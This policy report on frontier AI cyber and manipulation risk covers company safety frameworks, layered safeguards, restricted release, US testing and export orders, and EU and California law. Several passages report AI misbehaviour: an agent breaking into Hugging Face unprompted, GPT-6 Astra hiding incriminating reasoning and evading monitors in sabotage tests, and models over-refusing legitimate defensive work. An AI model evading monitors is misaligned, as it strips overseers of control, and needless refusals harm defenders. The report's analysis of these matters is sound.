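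Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model crosses the cyber threshold if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. A threshold based on added harm is more relevant than a list of abilities, but it is harder to test because the harm also depends on who uses the model and how well their targets are defended.

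The frameworks are a poor guide to what the companies did. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability, although Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its highest cyber level, the first model to do so, and began releasing it two days later. OpenAI held back the strongest cyber features and had delayed parts of the model's development to strengthen its safeguards. But a threshold only determines when a company must decide whether its safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI makes that decision itself.

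The definitions may also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August. OpenAI still used the existing definition of Critical when it assessed Astra in September.

### Whether manipulation has a threshold

In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, while Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own. A model crosses the threshold if someone could misuse it to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing additional harm on a severe scale.

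OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks, arguing that it did not meet the criteria for severe harm. The earlier framework had defined a Critical level at which a model could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's argument unconvincing. He accepted that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking the risk.

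OpenAI (2026) addressed manipulation again in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May to show how it meets new legal requirements. The document has three tiers for cyber capability, and the highest matches the definition of Critical. It lists harmful manipulation as a risk but gives it no tiers. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand.

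That argument has some support. An influence operation's success depends heavily on its audience, which a test of the model can't measure. A threshold that covers only the largest models would also miss small ones trained to persuade, like the one Hackenburg and colleagues used. However, monitoring is weak against slow, private manipulation, as shown by the filters that missed every romance-baiting conversation.

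OpenAI's definitions also fit propaganda better than fraud. The company's examples of manipulation are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns aimed at public opinion. Its examples of severe harm include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A fraud that took $5,000 from each of 300,000 people would cause $1.5 billion in losses, but it might count as 300,000 small incidents rather than one severe one.

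DeepMind's threshold covers more, but no accepted test shows when a model has crossed it. In experiments by Akbulut and colleagues at DeepMind, the same model influenced people far more on finance than on health, so a company could report very different results depending on the subject it tested.

| Framework | Cyber capability that triggers safeguards | Threshold for manipulating people |
|---|---|---|
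| Anthropic, July 2026 | None | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 and May 2026 | Automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finding and exploiting useful flaws automatically; stricter rules for new attacks on well-protected systems without human help | None since April 2025; named as a risk without tiers in May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe harm | Enough power to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations to add severe harm |

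### The layers of control

After release, companies rely on several layers of control. One is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose the test requests, and real attackers can change their approach after a refusal, so these figures are better evidence of the improvement than of how often attackers succeed.

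Cyber classifiers can block a request even if the model would have answered it. Some of OpenAI's classifiers examine the model's internal activity while it works, which may reveal a harmful task that the words alone do not. Account monitoring looks for patterns over a longer period. When OpenAI judges an account to be high-risk, its model refuses a wider range of requests and its monitoring covers more of what the user has done.

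Since the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI has also monitored what its agents do on their own initiative. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this monitoring covers every tool call by GPT-6 Astra, the released version of the model. It can pause a task in ChatGPT until the user reviews the action, or stop the task for customers who access the model through their own software. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, says the new monitoring requires about 20% more computation.

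This monitoring relies partly on the model's written reasoning, which is becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to, it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. But it broke security restrictions less often than its predecessor in ordinary tests, so the concern is mainly about later models or users who want the agent to hide what it is doing.

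OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* calls using several layers of protection "defense in depth". When the layers rely on the same clues, as they often do, the combined protection is much weaker than their individual miss rates suggest. A harmful request worded innocently enough to get past the model will probably get past the classifier too. Three layers that each missed 10% of harmful requests would together let through only one in a thousand if their misses were independent, but many more if they tended to miss the same requests.

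Identity checks and trusted access depend on who is asking. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the company's Daybreak programme, which has two tiers for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue provides a general-purpose model without the usual cyber filters, and Daybreak Red provides models trained specifically for security work, which refuse much less. Applicants verify their identity and make legal declarations about how they will use the models, and OpenAI monitors their work. Since September 2026, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that makes it harder to take over an account with a stolen password.

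OpenAI measured how often its models would respond to requests for advanced work such as building exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its filters on and 2% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95%. Blue access removes the filters, but this made almost no difference because the model still refused the requests. Much of what Red provides is therefore a model that will do this work, since GPT-5.6-Cyber was not always more skilled. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on a test of finding and reporting flaws, and on one test of building exploits under the standard limit.

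A company that grants such access has to trust the customer's security as well as the customer. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters have used stolen access keys for AI services, and a stolen key to a model with few safeguards would be much more useful to such criminals than an ordinary one.

### Why dual-use requests are hard to sort

Defenders and attackers often need the same information. If a company asks a model to prove that a flaw in its website is real, the proof helps the company's engineers decide how urgently to fix the flaw, but it could also help someone break in.

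Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) tested how well ten models handle this problem in *CyberDualEval*. They built 430 tasks from known flaws and practice challenges. For each, they separately asked the models to find and explain the flaw, to demonstrate that it exists, and to turn it into a working attack. They treated every explanation as safe and every working attack as risky. Demonstrations could be either, because one may only crash a program while another is almost a working attack.

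Three security experts with written guidelines rated each demonstration on a four-level scale by how much work would remain to turn it into an attack. The researchers set the boundary between safe and risky at the middle of the scale. In pairwise comparisons, the experts chose the same level 52.5% of the time and agreed on whether a demonstration was safe or risky 82.4% of the time. A classifier has to make the same judgement within moments, often without knowing who is asking.

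Demonstrations from the top level of the scale do help models build working attacks. The researchers tested two open-weight models with and without these demonstrations. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks with a demonstration and 15 without one, and MiMo V2.6 Pro succeeded on 26 with one and 21 without.

Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused 28 to 62% of the safe ones. The other two answered some risky requests and were poor at telling low-risk demonstrations from high-risk ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused anything, and they correctly completed 62 to 68% of the safe tasks that the researchers could check and 59 to 64% of the risky ones. The stricter models seem to have avoided helping attackers largely by being cautious about the whole subject.

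This caution hindered the response to the break-in at Hugging Face. Saebo and colleagues note that leading commercial agents refused to help the company with critical defensive work, so it switched to open-weight models that it hosted itself.

When attackers are rare, even an accurate filter will block more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose one security request in a thousand is malicious, and a filter catches 95% of malicious requests while wrongly blocking 1% of the others. In 100,000 requests, it would block 95 malicious ones and 999 legitimate ones, so about 91% of the blocked requests would be legitimate. The company could relax the filter, but then it would catch fewer attackers. Identity checks can ease this trade-off by giving the company information that the request doesn't contain.

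Long operations should in theory be easier for safeguards to stop, because there are more chances to detect them. If an attack needed three openly harmful requests, and each independently had an 8.5% chance of getting through, all three would succeed in about one of every 1,600 attempts. This advantage disappears if each part of the attack looks like ordinary administration or testing, as in the espionage campaign of 2025.

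Companies therefore need to connect what a user does across conversations. OpenAI made its safeguards better at this for Astra. But a legitimate security test can follow the same steps as an attack, so recognising the steps doesn't show whether the user has permission. OpenAI also warns that its safeguards may interrupt harmless work, including long-running agent tasks.

### Restricted release

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. It called the programme Project Glasswing and expanded it in June. Restricting release avoids much of the difficulty of sorting requests, because the company chooses the users first.

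The restriction on models of this class did not last long. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, as it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. If they wrongly flag a legitimate request, the user can still get an answer, which is less frustrating than a refusal. An attacker may get one too, so the protection depends on how much the weaker model can do.

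OpenAI has taken a similar approach with Daybreak. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations got GPT-6 Astra first, and that paying customers were due to get access within days. OpenAI limited its strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. In November it introduced a more specialised model, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as trained to find exploitable flaws and stay within the limits that researchers set. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) reports that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first.

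In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. He said no incident had prompted the company's new measures. The decision suggests that Anthropic did not consider its existing filters good enough for its next models. The pause does not affect models that are already public or that other companies sell.

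There is a little evidence that withholding a model keeps it from criminals. The attackers in the cyber cases that Anthropic reported in September used its weaker models, and the criminal who sought an unreleased Claude model never got it. The same cases show that safeguards on public models have limits, because those models helped attackers break into many organisations before Anthropic banned the attackers.

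### Whether a head start helps defenders

The argument for restricted release is that defenders can use the extra time to make software safer. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, calls this a "defender's window", a period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. OpenAI has offered defenders $1 billion in credits for its models, according to its *Daybreak*.

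Defenders benefit only if they find a flaw, fix it and install the fix before attackers get a model that can find the same flaw. Finding flaws has become the easiest of these steps. In August, OpenAI reported that it had used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 serious flaws in the core of one popular operating system, at least five in a mobile operating system, three in a database and two in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Google had fixed one of the V8 flaws. OpenAI was still working with others to report and repair the flaws in the operating systems and the database.

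The number of flaws found is therefore a poor measure of how much safer people are. If one developer needed two days to check, repair and test each of the 400 flaws, the work would take more than three years. Users would still have to install the updates.

How much fixing helps also depends on whether attackers find the same flaws as defenders. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws and defenders fix 90 of them. An attacker who finds ten of the original 100 at random still has about a 67% chance of finding at least one that is unfixed. The chance is much lower if the attacker uses a similar or weaker model that finds mostly the flaws the defenders' model found. Such overlap would strengthen the case for restricted release, and it seems plausible for attackers who rely on open-weight models that trail the best closed ones. Published counts do not measure this overlap, but researchers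 could do so by running an older open-weight model on software that a newer closed model has already checked.

Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public evidence about Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. This weakens the case that Mythos gave defenders a large head start, since they need to find flaws before they can fix them. The ability to build exploits helps attackers more directly than defenders, though a working exploit does show defenders that a flaw is dangerous and should be fixed first.

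The head start was also shorter than seven months. OpenAI soon released GPT-5.5 to the public, and Saebo and colleagues describe its cyber capabilities as comparable to or marginally better than Mythos Preview's. Fable 5 came out about two months after Mythos Preview. Both public models had safeguards, so attackers could not use them as freely as Glasswing's members could use Mythos Preview. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models, which attackers can use freely, were 4 to 7 months behind.

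A four-month head start might be enough for a software company that repairs a flaw in a week and updates its customers' computers automatically. It is probably too short for a hospital that must test every update on old equipment. It can harm the many small firms that install updates late, because attackers can learn about a flaw from its published fix.

Patching flaws quickly can introduce new faults. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), from the Associated Press, reported on failures in November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that a cyber attack caused the outages or that they were linked. But organisations were hurrying to repair flaws that AI had found, and the US director of national intelligence attributed the agency's outage to such repairs. One outage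 is little evidence of how often this happens, but it is a reason for defenders to repair the most dangerous flaws first.

The head start has probably helped organisations that write widely used software and can update it quickly, and through them many people who never use a frontier model. There is much less evidence that it helps organisations that update slowly. The number of flaws still exploitable in real systems six months after their discovery would be a better test than the number found.

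### The dispute over open release

One argument for openness is that developers might as well release their models' weights if open-weight models will soon match restricted ones anyway. Defenders could then use a capable model without a company's permission. Hugging Face's experience supports this. An organisation that runs a model itself can also examine stolen records or malicious programs without sending them to another company.

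Trusted access is likely to favour organisations that AI companies already know. A small charity or a volunteer who maintains an important program may struggle to prove who they are and what they are allowed to test. Foreign defenders also depend on American export decisions, such as the order of June 2026. Independent researchers can study open-weight models in ways that closed models do not allow. Saebo and colleagues, for example, used two open-weight models to measure how much a demonstration helps an attacker, a task that most of the closed models they tested would have refused.

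The case against publishing a model's weights is that nobody can undo it. When OpenAI finds that attackers have learned to evade a filter, it can change the filter for every user. It can also ban an account or stop an agent in the middle of a task. A developer that has published the weights can do none of this for copies running elsewhere. The only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and the open-weight models in CyberDualEval hardly refused even before anyone had tried to remove that training.

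Open release also gives defenders and attackers the model on the same day, but defenders need longer to benefit from it. This is the best reason to delay releasing a model that is far better at hacking than any existing open model.

It doesn't justify keeping the model closed forever. Once other developers' open-weight models have the same abilities, withholding one more model does little to hinder attackers and deprives defenders of a useful tool. A developer could publish the weights after others had caught up and the most serious flaws it found had been fixed for several months. This would be a reasonable compromise for cyber capabilities if small organisations could get trusted access during the delay. It would do less about manipulation, because small open-weight models are already persuasive and software updates don't protect people from them.

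## United States testing and export orders

In June 2026 the US government began to take part in AI companies' decisions about when to restrict their models and when to lift those restrictions. On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary government tests of the models most capable of cyber attack. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two models that Anthropic had already released.

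Government testing predated the June order, which gave security agencies the leading role. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, already had agreements giving it access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May.

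Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days to review a model, while the final version allows 30. Trump called off signing that draft in May because he worried that it would make American companies lose their lead over China.

### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. It also required them to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, must consult other officials before deciding whether a model crosses that threshold.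 Developers can ask for a decision while they are still developing a model.

The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These partners get the model early so that they can secure important systems, much as the organisations Anthropic selected for Project Glasswing did. Under the order's wording, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be before public release, though some accounts describe the period as ending with public release.

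Thirty days is long enough to run an existing test many times, since a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest simulated network took less than a day. But such a network takes months to build, so the review can work only if the government has hard enough tests ready before it receives a model.

The order also directs the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to work with companies that volunteer to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The clearinghouse is meant to keep organisations from duplicating each other's searches, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which to repair first and help distribute the repairs. This is a sensible use of government effort, because AI now finds flaws faster than people can fix them. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including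 covered models where appropriate.

The clearinghouse's funding is less certain. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the order relies on existing funds and that the Treasury had not requested money specifically for the clearinghouse for the 2027 financial year. It also warned that collecting details of models and cyber threats in federal systems could make those systems a target.

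Another part of the order prioritises prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers or to commit another crime during a break-in. It creates no new offences and relies on existing laws against identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud. It mentions AI agents, and the law firm Ropes & Gray advises companies to check that their agents do not exceed their authorised access to other people's systems. It is uncertain how far the computer intrusion law reaches in such cases, partly because the Supreme Court read it narrowly in 2021.

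The order contains no test for manipulation. A model that was exceptionally good at deceiving people would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. The order's priority for prosecutions depends on illegal access to a computer, so it does not include cases where a fraudster's agent only persuades a victim to send money, even though the fraudster may be guilty of wire fraud.

The order states that nothing in its section on testing authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. That clause limits only the powers created by that section. Another part of the order preserves any powers federal agencies have under other laws, and the Commerce Department soon used one of them.

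### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5, which went to a smaller group of customers, is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. On 12 June, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, whether they were abroad or in the United States.

Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because the directive took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

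Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, and US law can treat sharing it with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model. According to the law firm, the Commerce Department issued the directive on national security grounds, but the firm's analysis names no statute. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* calls the measure a licence requirement. If so, the administration required a licence for two models ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing.

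According to Anthropic, officials were concerned about a possible jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that might have let users get Fable 5's help with restricted security tasks, such as finding software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written evidence.

A ban based on nationality addressed that concern poorly, because an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. The government may have chosen it because export law let it act immediately. The ban also stopped Americans, but only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners.

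Some critics suspected other motives. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and was trying to designate the company a supply-chain risk. The think tank is strongly critical of Trump but accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. The government could have dispelled much of this suspicion by publishing its reasons.

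The ban most immediately harmed customers. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their software had to switch to another model or stop the service. Greenberg Traurig advised them to find out which of their employees were foreign nationals, and whether automated tools were sending those employees' requests to the banned models. As worded, the directive would also have barred AISI's British staff, who are among the few people outside the companies able to test such models thoroughly.

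Other harms are harder to measure. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argued that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. Eighteen days is probably too short for either effect to show, but a foreign company choosing a supplier may remember that the US government can cut off its access without notice.

The government ended the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to selected government organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that weeks of negotiations had brought "significant progress", and that Anthropic had committed to working with the government on standards for assessing model security. On 30 June, the department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, The Next Web reports. Fable 5 returned the next day. Researchers would need to know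 how often the jailbreak worked before and after the order to judge whether the order made Fable 5 safer.

### What the shutdown can show

The episode is good evidence that the government can quickly take offline a model that runs on an American company's computers. The same order would do little about an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

It gives much weaker evidence about whether a ban reduces attacks. Attackers could have switched to Anthropic's weaker models or to GPT-5.5, so a fall in attacks using Fable 5 would not show a fall in attacks overall. Fable 5 had also been public for only three days, which is too short to establish how much people normally misused it. Anthropic could still check its records to see whether suspicious users of Fable 5 moved to its other models.

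The order may have had more effect on other companies. On 26 June, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said it had limited the launch at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July, after the administration approved it.

The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and that the export order was an implicit threat to every developer. That is plausible, but the timing alone does not prove it. OpenAI was already working with the government, and Trump's order of 2 June had invited such cooperation. OpenAI might have agreed to a short delay even if Fable 5 had never gone offline.

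### The unpublished framework

Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration finished the voluntary testing framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. The executive order classified the tests and the threshold but not the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A White House official replied that the government did not have to share the framework with everyone just because it was unclassified.

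On 4 August, officials went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and some smaller companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Agreeing does not mean that a company has submitted a model, and the government has not published a list of those that have.

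People briefed on the meetings described some of the framework's contents to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review. During the 30 days, developers must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their employees' access and keep detailed records of who uses it.

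Limits on employees' access could make a model harder to steal or misuse before release. Nolan points out that these limits might also restrict a company's own use of its unreleased models, which many earlier proposals ignored. But officials asked companies to submit models as close to release as possible. A review that late would not prevent an accident like the one at Hugging Face, where most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI was still testing.

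The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. This avoids burdening developers who publish their models, but it leaves out the models that attackers can use most freely. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. Some companies also fear that the exclusion will hurt open-weight developers, because customers will prefer closed models that the government has reviewed.

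Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government examined several models or discussed them with their developers before the August meeting. These included Fable 5, Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 and Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber, which Google said it had made available to the government before release. These cases show that companies were willing to share models, but they predate the finished framework, so they cannot show how well it works.

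The government's evaluations are not public either, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. But the Commerce Department's testing centre and AISI jointly published results for the Chinese model Kimi K3. Their report gave scores on simulated networks without explaining how to attack a real one. The government could publish similar summaries for American models while keeping its most sensitive tests secret.

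The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether companies may share them with foreign governments. The second question matters to AISI because its work depends on early access to American models.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made another voluntary commitment to the White House, signing an accord with Trump (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor, and have independent board members oversee the results. The companies also agreed to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.

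The accord addresses the risk that an agent will break into a network without being told to. The executive order's tests of cyber capability do not cover this risk because they measure only whether an agent can break in. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

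### Whether testing should stay voluntary

When the White House announced the accord, the vice president stressed that the administration prefers cooperation to regulation (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The practical case for cooperation is speed, since officials could set up voluntary testing in two months without waiting for Congress, and can change the tests whenever models improve. Companies may also be more open with a government that cannot punish them for what it finds. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* suggested that a longer review might have seemed too burdensome in such a competitive industry.

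A company can refuse to take part, which is the obvious weakness. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The Congressional Research Service adds that the government could miss risks even with every major developer taking part, if it covers too few models or has too little time to examine them.

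Other critics think the system is too strong. Adam Thierer of the free-market think tank R Street calls it a "de facto licensing regime", and the left-leaning Center for American Progress uses almost the same words. The Center describes how an administration could give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other, or hold up one company's release while approving a competitor's. These abuses are hypothetical, but no published rule would prevent them.

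Both criticisms can be true. A company may lawfully ignore the framework, but it cannot be sure that the government won't respond with an export order. A cautious company may therefore comply with every request, while one that thinks officials will not act can refuse. The system's strictness depends on what officials decide in each case, so neither companies nor the public have much protection.

There is some justification for keeping the tests secret. A developer who knew the exact tests could train a model to score just below the threshold, and publishing them might reveal methods of attack. But these reasons don't justify hiding the procedure or the criteria for choosing trusted partners. The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that rules meant to protect the public cannot work if only technology companies know them. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) also criticised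 the hidden process, so the objection doesn't come only from people who want more regulation.

A different problem is that the NSA director plays a leading part in setting the standard and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside the process with the right expertise to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and one run by MITRE, assess the evaluation standards. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for trusted partners.

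These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. But some rely on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. Using them would still be an improvement, because a second team can notice a badly designed test even if both teams have the same sponsor. The proposal would add some time and cost.

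The NSA's other work could also discourage developers from participating. The Congressional Research Service notes that agencies could use the 30 days to examine both the offensive and defensive uses of a model. Ropes & Gray says foreign developers may be reluctant to give an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency. They would probably submit more models to a civilian tester, but that tester would still need the NSA's knowledge of how real attackers work.

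### A legal power to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House by three Republicans and three Democrats, is the fullest proposal to put federal oversight into law. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover a model's development and internal use as well as its release, so the secretary could have acted against OpenAI's unreleased research model if it had met that standard.

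The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons (including cyber weapons), committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. The bill does not list manipulation separately, and a fraud spread over many victims might not count as a single incident, as under OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

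A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The secretary would normally have to warn the developer and let it fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would need a written finding and last up to 90 days. The secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

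The largest developers would also have to hire independent, government-licensed verifiers and give them continuing access to company records. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours, so the government could learn of the risk even if the company didn't report it.

Under these rules, the government could still have taken Fable 5 offline for 18 days, but it would have had to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting the order. Anthropic could have challenged the evidence. It is doubtful that a jailbreak the company called narrow would have met the catastrophic risk standard.

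The bill might not prevent another order like the one in June, however. The bill would become the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk, but an administration could still argue that it was restricting exports for some other national security reason. Congress could close this gap by applying the same time limits and right of appeal to any order that takes a model offline. The Center for American Progress wants such protections whatever legal power the government uses, and suggests that Congress might also be able to override an order.

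A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal goes further than the FRONTIER Act, which would not require the government to approve each model before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill would make developers above a certain computing threshold submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them. Mandatory testing would catch a dangerous model earlier than an emergency order, but a slow or poorly equipped tester could also delay harmless models, including those that defenders need.

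The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced, and the bill was still in committee in early September (LegiScan, 2026). At the end of September, Duball wrote that Congress was at an impasse and that Trump still opposed federal legislation.

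## Binding law in Europe and the US states

Because Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act or anything like it, binding American rules specific to frontier models come from the states. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, applies to any company offering AI in the EU, wherever it is based. Lawmakers wrote all these rules before any agent was publicly known to have attacked a company unprompted, and the break-in at Hugging Face soon exposed gaps in them.

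### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans a short list of practices. One is selling or using an AI system that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A related ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

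The ban covers systems that have a manipulative effect, even if the company did not intend it. This is sensible, since a developer who trains a chatbot to make sales might unintentionally get a manipulative one. But the harm condition makes the ban narrow. Process harm, as Akbulut and colleagues use the term, does not break Article 5 on its own. A regulator must also show that the technique changed the decision. This is hard to prove, since in their experiments a model told to manipulate often changed no more minds than one without that instruction.

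### Systemic risks and the Code of Practice

The AI Act also regulates the most capable general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Since August 2025, providers of new models that pose such a risk have had to test them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

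The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies another way. The Code requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to assess four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each of these signatories must decide in advance how much of each risk is acceptable, test the model against that standard, and send the Commission's AI Office a report before release. It must also make a first report within five days of learning that its model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

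The Code's inclusion of harmful manipulation was significant because OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework three months earlier. The Code is probably why OpenAI's 2026 governance document lists the risk at all. But the Code describes harmful manipulation as influence on large populations or on people who make high-stakes decisions, which fits election interference much better than fraud against one lonely person.

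Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the part on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying the Code went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories, which matters because Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models.

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The break-in at Hugging Face happened about three weeks before that date, so OpenAI could object that any fine for it would be retroactive. The Commission can still ask what OpenAI has done since then to prevent another break-in.

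### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes its approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving the state ways to check them. The law covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

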